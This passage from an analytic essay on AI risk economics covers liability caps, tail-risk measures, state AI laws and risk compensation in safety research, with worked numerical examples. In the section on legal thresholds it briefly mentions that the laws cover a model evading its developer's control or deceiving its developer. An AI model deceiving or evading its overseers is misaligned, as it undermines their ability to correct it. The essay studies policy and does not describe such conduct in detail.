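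Cover in the billions would also leave most of a large disaster uninsured. Trout and colleagues consider a disaster that does $100 billion of direct damage, and think it could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown. For the most extreme risks they suggest a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops. A backstop would compensate victims, but developers would be no more careful than under a liability cap unless they paid for the backstop in advance, at a price that fell as their systems became safer.

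### Smaller disasters or rarer ones

Shavell's model assumes that care makes accidents less likely but not less harmful. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003) dropped that assumption in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*. Their example is a ship, on which navigation equipment makes a wreck less likely and lifeboats make it less deadly. They found that a liability cap can have quite different effects without Shavell's assumption, and they treat legal caps and limited assets as the same problem.

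When precautions only reduce the size of the harm, a liability cap leads to either the right amount of precaution or none. A developer pays for all of the harm up to the cap and nothing beyond it. If it lets the harm exceed the cap, spending money to make the accident a little less bad doesn't reduce what it pays.

Suppose an accident has a 10 percent chance of happening and would do 100 units of harm, and a containment measure that costs 2 would reduce the harm to 20. With the measure, the developer's expected cost is 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4. Without it, the expected cost is 10 under full liability, 5 under a liability cap of 50 and 3 under a cap of 30. The developer therefore still pays for containment under a cap of 50, so safety is unaffected, but does not under a cap of 30, even though the harm from a contained accident would be well below that cap.

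If the developer can also pay to prevent accidents, a liability cap may make it spend too much on prevention. Suppose the chance of an accident is 1/(1+*s*), where *s* is the amount of prevention and each unit costs 0.2, and the same containment measure is available. Under full liability, the developer buys containment and sets the chance of an accident at 10 percent. Under a cap of 30, it drops containment. Each accident then costs it 30 instead of 20, so it cuts the chance to about 8 percent. The cap improves safety if safety means the probability of avoiding disaster, but it makes the largest possible loss five times as big and raises the average harm from 2 to about 8.

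In 1972, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-insurance, which is spending that reduces the size of a loss, from self-protection, which is spending that reduces its probability. For AI, emergency plans and backup systems are self-insurance, while training a model not to pursue dangerous aims is self-protection. Many measures do both, just as driving more slowly makes a crash less likely and less severe.

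Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that a more risk-averse person always spends more on self-insurance, but not always on self-protection. Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and Choice*, explain that someone who pays for self-protection and suffers the loss anyway ends up worse off than if they had paid nothing. Self-insurance, by contrast, improves the outcome if the loss occurs.

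Under quadratic utility, risk aversion raises spending on self-protection only if the probability of loss is below one-half. If the chance of losing *L* is *q*, the variance is *q*(1−*q*)*L*², which peaks at even odds, as in Jensen's example. A risk-neutral person chooses the spending that maximises average wealth. Spending slightly more than that lowers *q* but hardly changes the average, so a person with quadratic utility, who cares only about mean and variance, decides based on the variance. Lowering *q* reduces the variance when *q* is below one-half, so the risk-averse person spends more than the risk-neutral one, but it increases the variance when *q* is above one-half, so the risk-averse person spends less.

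This exception can matter even though most people put the chance of an AI disaster well below one-half. Gollier and colleagues report later work in which the threshold depends on the utility function and can be much lower for severe losses. The table uses the utility function −e^(−*ax*) and a 10 percent chance of losing 10. Both measures reduce the average loss by 0.1.

| Risk aversion | Would pay to cut the chance from 10 to 9 percent | Would pay to cut the loss from 10 to 9 |
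|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| *a* = 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| *a* = 1 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| *a* = 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Maximin | 0 | 1 |

Mild risk aversion raises the value of both containment, which makes a loss smaller, and prevention, which makes it less likely. As risk aversion grows stronger, the value of containment keeps rising but the value of prevention falls. Someone who follows maximin, judging each option only by its worst possible outcome, would pay nothing for prevention. The argument for subsidising safety because the public is more cautious than developers is therefore much stronger for containment than for prevention.

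This exception does not apply to extinction. Money spent on prevention makes a survivable disaster harder to bear, but it cannot make extinction any worse. A more risk-averse public should therefore pay more to prevent extinction. Containment is of little use in this case because no one survives to benefit from it.

### Size thresholds in law

California's SB 53 (reproduced in the law archive AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk partly by size. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

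New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Cooley in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Legislators could easily have chosen different numbers. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported that New York's original bill set the threshold at 100 or more people, and a California State Assembly analysis shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100.

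The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines systemic risk in terms of significant effects on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights that could spread widely, but it doesn't specify a number of deaths or a sum of money. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that create such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Because this threshold measures an input to training, a model can exceed it without being able to cause any particular amount of harm.

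None of these thresholds caps harm. California's SB 53 uses its threshold to determine which risks a large developer must assess, plan for and publish information about, but it does not forbid the developer to release a model that carries such a risk. In the notation of a chance constraint, the law specifies the loss *ℓ* but gives no probability *α*, only the words "foreseeable and material". It also puts an event that could kill 51 people in the same category as one that could kill everyone.

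Because the definition covers single incidents, a model that contributed to one death in each of 51 incidents would not meet it. The reporting rules are wider and require developers to report any loss of control that causes even one death or injury, as well as some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if no one has been hurt. Regulators can therefore learn from failures too small to meet the definition.

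An Illinois bill, SB 3444, uses a size threshold for the opposite purpose. Fortune (2026) reported in April that it would free frontier developers from liability for harms that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The protection would apply only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026).

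This protection discourages safety more than an ordinary liability cap does, because liability drops to zero once the harm is large enough. Suppose an accident would injure 150 people, and a containment measure would reduce that to 80. The developer could owe nothing without the measure but damages to 80 people with it, so it has a financial reason not to contain the accident. A court might find that decision reckless, which would remove the protection, but the victims would have to prove recklessness.

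In the bill's defence, its conditions work somewhat like a negligence rule, which Shavell found can lead even a company with limited assets to take care. But the benefit depends on how much care the conditions demand. In the earlier example, where full liability would lead the developer to choose *s* = 99, a standard requiring only *s* = 9 would leave the chance of disaster at 10 percent. Avoiding recklessness is a lower standard than taking reasonable care, and a developer can publish a safety report without making its model any safer.

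## When the four definitions agree and when they conflict

A policy satisfies first-order stochastic dominance if everyone who prefers more to less would consider a project at least as good with the policy as without it. It satisfies second-order stochastic dominance if everyone who prefers more to less and also dislikes risk would consider the project at least as good. A policy that passes either test cannot worsen certain measures of safety, although it may worsen others.

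Let *Y* be the outcome of a project before a policy and *X* the outcome after it, with higher numbers better. The policy is a first-order improvement if it does not raise the chance of ending up at or below any level *z*:

P(*X* ≤ *z*) ≤ P(*Y* ≤ *z*) for all *z*.

It is a second-order improvement if it does not raise the average shortfall below any target *z*:

E[max(*z* − *X*, 0)] ≤ E[max(*z* − *Y*, 0)] for all *z*.

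Every first-order improvement is also a second-order one, because a project that is less likely to fall below each level also has a smaller average shortfall from each level. A second-order improvement that leaves the mean unchanged is a mean-preserving contraction, which Rothschild and Stiglitz showed every risk-averse person accepts.

Papers define second-order dominance in two ways, so their results can look contradictory. *Consistent Measures of Risk* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2006) lists variance among the measures that agree with second-order dominance, while *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński) says that variance can conflict with it. Both are right, because the first paper's definition requires equal means and the second paper's, the one given above, allows the mean to rise.

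### What each improvement guarantees

In the table below, success probability is the chance of staying above some fixed level that counts as a disaster.

| Measure | First-order improvement | Mean-preserving contraction | Any second-order improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean outcome | Never falls | Stays the same | Never falls |
| Success probability | Never falls | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |
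| VaR | Never rises | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |
| CVaR | Never rises | Never rises | Never rises |
| Largest possible loss | Never rises | Never rises | Never rises |
| Variance | Can rise or fall | Never rises | Can rise or fall |

The entries for a first-order improvement follow almost directly from its definition. Setting *z* at the level that counts as a disaster shows that success probability cannot fall. The new project is no more likely to fall below any level, so if we rank each project's outcomes from worst to best, the new project's outcome at each rank is at least as good as the old one's. VaR is therefore no higher at any probability. CVaR is an average of VaRs, so it cannot rise either. If the old project had no chance of losing more than *w*, the new project's chance is no higher and must also be zero.

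Variance is the exception because it also counts better-than-expected outcomes as risk, so variance rises when Jensen's developer improves its chance of success from 10 to 50 percent.

For a contraction, it helps to think of the old project as the new one plus random noise that averages zero whatever the new project's outcome. Such noise adds its own variance to the total, so removing it cannot raise the variance. CVaR takes one more step. A duality theorem that Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove makes it possible to calculate CVaR from average shortfalls:

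CVaR(*α*) = min over *z* of {E[max(*z* − *X*, 0)]/*α* − *z*}.

A contraction makes none of these shortfalls larger, so it cannot raise the minimum. It cannot raise the largest loss either. If the old project never lost more than *w*, its average shortfall below −*w* was zero. The new project's must then also be zero, which means it never loses more than *w*.

Any second-order improvement combines a first-order improvement with a contraction, so it guarantees only what both of those guarantee. Of the safety measures in the table, only CVaR and the largest possible loss never get worse under a second-order improvement, which is a change that every risk-averse person would accept. This is a good reason to prefer CVaR to VaR or variance, if the modeller calculates it correctly. Daníelsson and colleagues warn that many practitioners instead average all the outcomes that are at least as bad as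 VaR. That average can get worse even after a first-order improvement when single outcomes have positive probability, as they do in most models of AI disasters.

Suppose a project has a 0.5 percent chance of losing 100 and otherwise breaks even. VaR at the 1 percent level is zero, so the shortcut averages every outcome that is no better than breaking even. Here that includes all outcomes, and the result is 0.5. Now suppose the project gains 10 half the time, with the chance of the loss unchanged. The shortcut leaves out the gains, so its result doubles to 1, although the true CVaR is 50 in both cases.

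A modeller who wants a single score that includes the mean could take the mean and subtract the average shortfall below it. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński proved in earlier work that a second-order improvement never lowers this score. The earlier project, with a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 percent chance of losing 10, scores 8 − 1.8, or 6.2, whereas its mean-variance score was −10.

### A contraction that makes losses more common

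Success probability and VaR are the weak points in the contraction column, as one example shows. A project has a 10 percent chance of losing 10 and a 90 percent chance of gaining 10/9, or about 1.1. A redesign changes this to equal chances of losing 1 and gaining 1.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 11.1 | 1 |
| Largest possible loss | 10 | 1 |
| CVaR at 5 percent | loss of 10 | loss of 1 |
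| CVaR at 20 percent | loss of 4.4 | loss of 1 |
| VaR at 5 percent | loss of 10 | loss of 1 |
| VaR at 20 percent | gain of 1.1 | loss of 1 |
| Chance of a loss | 10 percent | 50 percent |

The redesign is a contraction because adding noise to the new project, in the form of fair bets, recreates the old one. Someone who has lost 1 takes a bet with a 19 percent chance of ending at −10 and an 81 percent chance of ending at 10/9. Someone who has gained 1 takes a bet with a 1 percent chance of ending at −10 and a 99 percent chance of ending at 10/9. Since losing 1 and gaining 1 are equally likely, the overall chance of ending at −10 is half of 19 percent plus half of 1 percent, or 10 percent, as in the old project.

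Every risk-averse person would therefore accept the redesign, although it makes a loss five times as likely. A regulator who counted any loss as a disaster would reject it, but for one who counted only losses greater than 1, it would remove the danger altogether.

Daníelsson and colleagues show that the reversal begins at the outcome level where the two projects' probabilities of falling short cross. Below that level, the contracted project is less likely to fall short than the other, so success probability and VaR agree with the other measures. Just above it, the contracted project is more likely to fall short. Here the probabilities cross at 10 percent, so VaR improves at any stricter level, such as 5 percent, and worsens at 20 percent.

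A regulator can thus avoid the conflict by looking far enough into the tail, but how far depends on the probability of the disaster. In the earlier redesign that replaced a 0.9 percent chance of losing 10 with a 1.8 percent chance of losing 5, VaR got worse at the 1 percent level but would have improved at the 0.5 percent level.

Many policies fail both tests, and reversing them would fail both too. In the earlier subsidy example, the developer's chance of success rises from 90 to 95 percent, but the developer also raises performance from 10 to 15. The change is not a second-order improvement because the largest loss grows, and undoing it would not be one either because the mean would fall from 13.5 to 8. Risk-averse people can reasonably disagree about such a policy.

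CVaR can still give a partial answer. *On partial stochastic comparisons based on tail values at risk* (2024) proposes comparing CVaR only from a chosen tail level onward when a complete ranking is impossible or only large losses matter. In the subsidy example, CVaR is higher after the subsidy for any share of worst outcomes below 6 percent and lower for any share above it. Regulators who look only at the worst 5 percent of outcomes, or a smaller share, would all agree that the subsidy made the project more dangerous. A regulator who looked at the worst 10 percent would conclude the opposite, because the average outcome there improves from a loss of 10 to zero.

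Trout and colleagues report that AI incidents per unit of use appear to be falling, but they also see signs that the worst losses are growing. If both trends are real, each use of AI is becoming safer when safety is defined as the probability of success, but more dangerous when it is defined by the size of the worst outcome.

### When disasters come in only one size

These conflicts mostly disappear if success always gains *G*, disaster always loses *D*, and a policy changes only the chance of disaster, *q*. Lowering *q* is then a first-order improvement. The expected loss from disaster, *qD*, falls, and VaR and CVaR cannot rise. The largest loss stays at *D* until *q* reaches zero. The variance is

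*q*(1 − *q*)(*G* + *D*)²,

which falls as *q* falls, provided that *q* is below one-half. As long as disaster is less likely than not, no measure gets worse, although some of them may not respond.

A model of this kind cannot produce a mean-preserving contraction, because changing the spread requires changing *q*, which also changes the mean. Its results will look robust to the definition of safety because the modeller has removed the cases in which the definition matters.

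Fudenberg and Koh's race between two firms comes close to this, because it has only one kind of disaster, which permanently ends both firms' profits. They mention that firms would hold back more readily if they bore some of the losses to society, but the model has no variable for the size of those losses. It can therefore support conclusions about how likely a disaster is under racing or restraint, but we cannot use it to evaluate a policy that makes disasters smaller and more frequent.

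The definitions can conflict again when the model includes one more size of disaster. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 100, a 1 percent chance of an accident with a loss of 10, and otherwise causes no loss. A shutdown mechanism turns half of the catastrophes into accidents, but it also causes false alarms 4.5 percent of the time, each with a loss of 10.

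The average loss is 1.1 with or without the mechanism, so this is another contraction. Variance and CVaR at the 1 percent level both fall from about 100 to 55, but the chance of some harm rises from 2 percent to 6.5 percent. A model with only one kind of disaster can't capture both effects. If it counts every loss as a disaster, the mechanism more than triples the risk, but if it counts only catastrophes, the mechanism halves the risk and the losses from false alarms are left out.

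The condition that disaster is less likely than not can also fail. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a full-speed scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan fitted this figure to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating it from data. Starting from 75 percent, any policy that lowers the chance but leaves it above 25 percent raises the variance. The fivefold increase in safety research from Gan's other model, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 53.6 percent, would raise the variance by about a third if success and catastrophe each had a fixed value. A modeller who believed such a forecast and defined safety as low variance would have to call the extra research dangerous.

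### What each measure needs as input

Success probability requires a threshold for disaster. VaR requires a probability level and a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, but no judgment about how much worse one outcome is than another. Variance, expected loss and CVaR all require a numerical scale of harm, and a cap on harm requires a known maximum.

First-order dominance depends only on the order of outcomes, so it survives any change of scale that keeps the order, but second-order dominance may not. If harm is the number of deaths, the certain death of 80 million people second-order dominates a 1 percent chance that all 8 billion die, because it has the same expected harm and less risk. If a regulator instead scores disasters by powers of ten, the certain loss scores 7.9 and the gamble averages only 0.1, so the certain loss no longer dominates. A regulator should therefore not choose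 between these prospects using a scale picked for convenience.

This scale is the hardest input to supply for AI. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm, and acknowledges that its risk ratings mean little in practice until someone calibrates harm for the relevant field and sets acceptable limits. Carpenter and colleagues point out that even a basic model of catastrophic losses assumes a distribution of losses for each event. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing limits on misuse on expected harm, but finds the evidence on biological risks too limited to support a number.

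Some harms may not fit on one scale. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the risk of an AI agent must be a list or set of values instead of a single number. A modeller can still compare policies one kind of harm at a time, but cannot rank them overall when, for example, a policy reduces deaths but increases the loss of political freedom.

Extinction causes a more serious problem for expected loss and CVaR. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases for advanced AI, observes that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite in a standard risk assessment. If so, every policy with any chance of extinction has an infinite expected loss and an infinite CVaR. Neither measure can then rank a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction as safer than an even chance, but success probability can. As with Weitzman's dismal theorem, a modeller has to assign extinction a finite loss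 before CVaR is useful.

Even with an agreed scale, CVaR is harder to estimate than VaR. Yamai and Yoshiba (2005), in *Value-at-risk versus expected shortfall*, found that CVaR needs a larger sample for the same accuracy. CVaR has the best guarantees but is among the measures that need the most data, and there is no sample of AI catastrophes from which to estimate it.

A threshold is much easier to write down, but it does not include a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a developer that defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The developer does not state what probability it would tolerate for any specific risk, so nobody can check whether a model meets the standard.

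Developers often avoid the problem by measuring marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how many rely on this measure and choose different baselines. Marginal risk can stay low while total risk grows. If each of ten successive models adds half a percentage point of risk compared with the one before, all of them satisfy a one-point limit on marginal risk, but total risk rises by five points.

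Some narrow systems, such as an agent with a fixed spending limit, have a known maximum harm. For general-purpose AI, the only certain maximum may be the death of everyone, in which case a cap on harm ranks policies no better than maximin does.

A modeller without reliable probabilities can still set out the trade-offs. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who lets an AI make risky decisions, such as whom to treat, without knowing whether its aims match the designer's own. The paper calculates the best combinations of best-case and worst-case payoff that the designer can reach by limiting the AI's information and how often it may treat people. A designer who accepts a worse worst case lets the AI decide for more people, starting with those whose outcomes are most uncertain and then adding those whose outcomes are more predictable. The analysis does not identify one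 safest policy, because the designer still has to choose how bad a worst case to accept.

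## Funding safety research when developers respond by taking more risk

Safety research makes a given AI system less dangerous, but developers may respond to the lower risk by building more capable systems or deploying them more widely, which undoes some of the safety gain. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

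The earlier subsidy example assumed that the developer would respond by raising performance from 10 to 15. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* derives the response from what the developer wants.

### A developer with no competitors

In Trammell's model, people outside the company do an amount *s* of safety research, and the developer then chooses performance *p*. The AI either causes an existential catastrophe, which the developer scores as zero, or it works, and the developer gets a utility of *k* + *p*. The constant *k* is how much better the developer considers life without the AI than a catastrophe. The probability of survival is e^(−*p*/*s*), so the developer maximises

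(*k* + *p*)e^(−*p*/*s*).

A little more performance raises the utility of survival by a proportion 1/(*k* + *p*) for each unit added, and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/*s*. The developer stops where the two are equal, which is at *p* = *s* − *k*. The probability of survival is then

e^(−(1−*k*/*s*)).

If *s* is below *k*, the developer releases nothing and survival is certain.

With *k* = 1, raising *s* from 2 to 4 leads the developer to triple performance, from 1 to 3, and survival falls from 61 to 47 percent. If performance had stayed at 1, survival would have risen to 78 percent. With *k* = 0, meaning that the developer thinks life without AI is no better than a catastrophe, the developer doubles performance whenever *s* doubles, and survival stays at 37 percent regardless of how much research is done. Research raises survival only if *k* is negative, meaning that the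 developer would rather risk extinction than live without AI. Trammell thinks a positive *k* is more typical.

When *k* = 1, funding research makes the world less safe if safety means the probability of success. The same is true if safety means low variance, because the variance of the developer's utility roughly quadruples. Safety doesn't change under the other two definitions. The catastrophe is as bad as before, and its probability is far above 1 percent with or without the funding, so it makes up all of the worst 1 percent of outcomes.

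The research raises the developer's expected utility from 1.21 to 1.89, so anyone who shared the developer's preferences would welcome it. Suppose the public gets 1 + *bp* if the AI works, where *b* is the value of a unit of performance to the public relative to its value to the developer. The public then gains from the research if *b* is above about 0.17. A follower of maxipok would still oppose the research, but a planner like Jones's, who accepts some risk of extinction in return for growth, might not.

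One commenter on the post thought that AI developers and safety researchers mainly disagree about how large the risk is, and doubted that they differ much in how much risk they would accept for a given benefit. Trammell replied that preferences do seem to differ, because some people care mostly about the next few decades and others about the whole future. If the commenter is right, a fall in the probability of survival is a weaker objection to safety research than it looks, although a developer that underestimates the risk would still take too much.

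### Safety research as a discount on performance

Trammell explains the result by comparing the developer to someone shopping for carrots and potatoes. If a new farming technique makes carrots cheaper, the shopper will probably buy more carrots, but may buy more potatoes, fewer, or the same number. In the model, performance corresponds to carrots and survival to potatoes. Doubling *s* lets the developer have twice the performance at the same probability of survival, so safety research is like the technique that makes carrots cheaper.

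How the developer uses the saving depends on *k*. When *k* = 0, the developer uses all of the saving to increase performance and leaves survival unchanged. When *k* is positive, performance and survival are closer substitutes, so the developer also gives up some survival for more performance, because each gain in performance now requires a smaller sacrifice of survival.

The result also holds for survival functions other than the exponential, provided that more research lets the developer multiply any level of performance by the same factor without changing the chance of survival. One such function is 1 − *p*²/*s*. With *k* = 0, it gives a two-thirds chance of survival whatever the value of *s*. With *k* = 1, raising *s* from 5 to 16 leads the developer to double performance from 1 to 2, and the chance of survival falls from 80 to 75 percent.

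Plenty of research will not meet the condition, because it helps some systems more than others. Suppose *k* = 1 and the developer can release either a modest system with *p* = 1, which humanity has a 60 percent chance of surviving, or a powerful one with *p* = 3, which humanity has a 25 percent chance of surviving. The developer releases the modest system because its expected utility is 1.2, compared with 1.0 for the powerful one.

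- If research raises survival with the modest system to 80 percent and does nothing for the powerful one, the developer's choice stays the same and the public gets the full benefit.
- If research raises the two figures to 70 and 40 percent, both systems are safer. But the powerful one now has the higher expected utility, 1.6 against 1.4, so the developer switches to it and survival drops from 60 to 40 percent.

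Trammell therefore suggests favouring safety work on systems that developers were going to release anyway, other things being equal. But developers already have their own reasons to work on those systems, so other things may not be equal.

In Jensen's two-outcome example, the probability of success depends only on *s*, so the developer's response makes failures larger, not more likely. When research raises the chance of success from 90 to 95 percent, a developer with *a* = 1 raises performance from about 1.1 to 1.5, and the largest possible loss grows by a third. The definition of safety under which a modeller finds risk compensation therefore depends on whether performance in the model affects only the probability of disaster or only its size.

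### When performance has a ceiling

Trammell first assumes that the developer can raise performance without limit, then calls this unrealistic. Even if safety were no concern, some system would be the most profitable to release at any given time, because greater performance also costs more. The table compares the original model with one in which performance cannot exceed 3, using *k* = 1 for both.

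| Safety research (*s*) | Survival with no ceiling | Survival if performance cannot exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 2 | 61 percent | 61 percent |
| 4 | 47 percent | 47 percent |
| 6 | 43 percent | 61 percent |
| 30 | 38 percent | 90 percent |

With a ceiling, safety research first lowers survival and then raises it. Aviation seems to have followed this path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was safe enough for wide use, further improvements greatly reduced the number of crashes per flight. Airlines had little reason to offset these improvements by flying recklessly, since that would save passengers a few minutes at most.

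Racing drivers have more reason to respond to safety improvements by driving faster, because a slight gain in speed can decide who wins, and the evidence for this response appears especially strong among NASCAR drivers. Races between AI developers may strengthen the effect for the same reason. Fudenberg and Koh found that both firms racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety progresses almost as fast as the maximum speed of development.

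The sudden turn at *s* = 4 in the table comes from assuming a hard ceiling. Trammell expects a real developer to respond at least a little at every level of safety.

### How strongly developers are likely to respond

Hedlund's 2000 review of evidence from other fields, as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises it, found that people compensate for safety measures in some settings and not in others. Hedlund named four factors that affect whether they do: how visible the measure is, how effective people think it is, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. An AI developer would score high on most of these, because it knows which safety techniques it has adopted, profits from greater performance, and decides what to release. But the review mostly covered personal injury and health, and companies may respond differently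 from individuals.

Trammell does not claim to know how large the effect is for AI, but guesses that compensation is usually only partial. Efforts to make things safer generally seem to reduce accidents. Developers also take time to respond, and until they do, nothing offsets the benefit of the research. This delay makes the effect hard to measure, because a researcher who sees no change in a company's plans a month after publishing a paper has learned little about the long run. And if a developer settles on a system before outsiders do their safety work, that work cannot affect its choice.

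A more basic objection is that safety research can lead developers to hold back less only if they are already holding back. A commenter on the post saw little such restraint, and argued that if developers always go as fast as they can, safety work is straightforwardly good. Trammell largely agreed about the present but expected restraint to grow, because developers would have more reason for caution once AI offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

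More recently, safety and security concerns have sometimes limited deployment. In June 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. A better safeguard would have led to wider use, as in risk compensation, although the caution came from the government rather than the developer.

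The commenter also thought the model leaves out a second benefit of much safety research. Such research gives developers a shared understanding of how large the risks are, making it less likely that one unusually optimistic company presses ahead while the others wait.

That benefit could be considerable, because overestimating safety can greatly reduce survival in Trammell's model. With *k* = 1 and *s* = 2, survival is 61 percent. If a research project convinces the developer that *s* has doubled to 4 when it hasn't changed, performance triples and survival falls to 22 percent. If the project really does double *s* and the developer doesn't notice, survival rises to 78 percent. Researchers can rarely bring about the second case, since a developer normally has to know about a technique to use it, but they can avoid the first by not overstating their results. This is difficult because, as Gan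 notes, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

### The same response when safety means lower variance

Trammell's model has only one kind of disaster, so it cannot show how a developer's response changes the distribution of losses. The following illustration, which is not from the post, replaces the two outcomes with a bell curve. The outcome has a mean of *p* and a variance of *p*²/*s*. Performance raises the average and widens the spread, and safety research narrows it. The developer maximises the mean minus half the variance,

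*p* − *p*²/(2*s*),

which is the mean-variance score with *a* = 1. The best choice is *p* = *s*. The table shows what happens when *s* rises from 1 to 4, first with the developer free to respond and then with performance capped at its original level.

| Measure | *s* = 1, *p* = 1 | *s* = 4, developer chooses *p* = 4 | *s* = 4, performance capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean outcome | 1 | 4 | 1 |
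| Variance | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Chance of a negative outcome | 15.9 percent | 2.3 percent | 2.3 percent |
| 1 percent quantile | −1.33 | −0.65 | −0.16 |
| Average loss in the worst 1 percent | 1.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 percent quantile | −2.09 | −2.18 | −0.55 |

When the developer is free to respond, the variance quadruples, so safety research fails badly if safety means lower variance. But the research still reduces the chance of a negative outcome, however the developer responds, because that chance depends only on the mean divided by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), and this ratio is √*s* at every level of performance.

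Whether tail risk rises or falls depends on the size of loss the regulator chooses as a threshold. The chance of losing more than 2 stays at about 0.135 percent. The chance of exceeding a threshold falls if the threshold is below 2 and rises if it is above 2. A loss of more than 4 becomes about 110 times as likely, although its probability is still only about 1 in 32,000.

The developer's response also weakens Jensen's case for subsidising safety, which rested on the public being more risk-averse than the developer. The research raises the developer's score from 0.5 to 2. A public with *a* = 2 gains nothing, because it scores the project at zero both before and after the research. With *a* = 3, the public's score falls from −0.5 to −2. A public more than twice as risk-averse as the developer should therefore refuse to fund the research unless something limits performance. This problem did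 not arise in the earlier bell-curve example because the average outcome was fixed, so the developer could not use the extra safety to take on more risk.

A limit on tail risk does not do this reliably. Suppose a regulator allows at most a 1 percent chance of an outcome below −1, and the developer, now interested only in the average, raises performance as far as the rule permits. Performance is then about 0.75 when *s* = 1 and 6.1 when *s* = 4. The chance of an outcome below −1 is 1 percent in both cases, but the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases rises from 1.26 to 2.04. As with the investor in Basak and Shapiro's model, the rule does not limit the size of losses beyond the threshold. Once *s* is above about 5.4, the rule permits any level of performance.

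Limiting CVaR helps only down to the tail probability the regulator chooses. If the regulator capped the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases at 1.26, a developer with *s* = 4 could raise performance to about 3.8. The average loss in the worst 0.1 percent would still rise, from about 1.8 to 2.6.

### Holding performance fixed

Every measure of risk improves in the last column of the table, because a binding cap on performance stops the developer from trading the extra safety for more performance. The research therefore reduces risk by the full amount. In Trammell's model with *k* = 1, the research lowers survival from 61 to 47 percent without a cap, but raises it to 78 percent with a cap of 1. The cap only helps if it binds. In the bell-curve example, a cap of 5 would not change the developer's choice of 4.

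The cap also removes three-quarters of the average benefit. Once the research has raised *s* to 4, a public with *a* = 1 scores the uncapped project at 2 and the capped one at 0.875, so it would prefer no cap. A public with *a* above 1.6 would prefer the cap. The case for combining research with a cap therefore still depends on how much the public dislikes risk, even though the combination lowers every measure of risk.

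*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much safety research might reduce the chance of catastrophe when capability follows a fixed schedule. A regulator moves some of a developer's computing power from serving customers to safety research. Capability research keeps its share, so every new capability arrives on the same date as before. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during takeoff, the period from the automation of coding to AI that outperforms top experts. In the full-speed scenario described earlier, the reallocation lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

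Both results amount to cutting the total hazard by nearly half, so a developer who can respond by taking more risk would have to almost double the remaining hazard to cancel the gain. Much of the benefit comes from doing the research early, because knowledge gained at the start reduces the danger from every later system.

Computing power for safety research can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research would slow the developer down and give safety knowledge more time to build up, but would delay the benefits that customers get from better models. In Gan's baseline, it is better to take the computing power from customers if they can use more than about 37 percent of what capability research frees when it ends. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too.

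Safety work can also speed up capability research directly. This differs from risk compensation, and Gan models it separately. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, may have had both effects. It made models more reliable, which may have made companies more comfortable releasing powerful ones, and it may also have helped them build more powerful models.

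### Minimum standards that backfire

Developers can respond to outside safety work by doing less of their own, even if performance stays the same. Trammell calls this crowding out, to distinguish it from risk compensation. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a general-purpose developer builds an AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. Crowding out explains why a weak minimum standard can make the resulting product less safe.

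Safety in this model is a quality level that the two companies raise by investing in anything that reduces the probability or severity of harm. In the simplest version, which Laufer and colleagues set out in 2025, safety is the only thing the companies choose. The general-purpose developer raises safety from zero to some level at a cost equal to the square of that level. The specialist can raise it further, at a cost equal to the square of the increase. Safer products sell better, so revenue equals the final level of safety, and in this version the companies split the revenue equally.

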